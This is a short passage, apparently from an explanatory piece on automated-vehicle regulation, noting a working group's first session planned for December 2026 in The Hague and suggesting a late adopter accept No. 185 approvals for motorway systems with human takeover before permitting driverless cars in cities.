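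The group that will handle these changes planned its first session for December 2026 in The Hague. A late adopter could reasonably accept No. 185 approvals immediately for motorway systems, where a person can still take over, and wait for the revised text and a few years of incident reports before allowing cars with nobody at the wheel in its cities.
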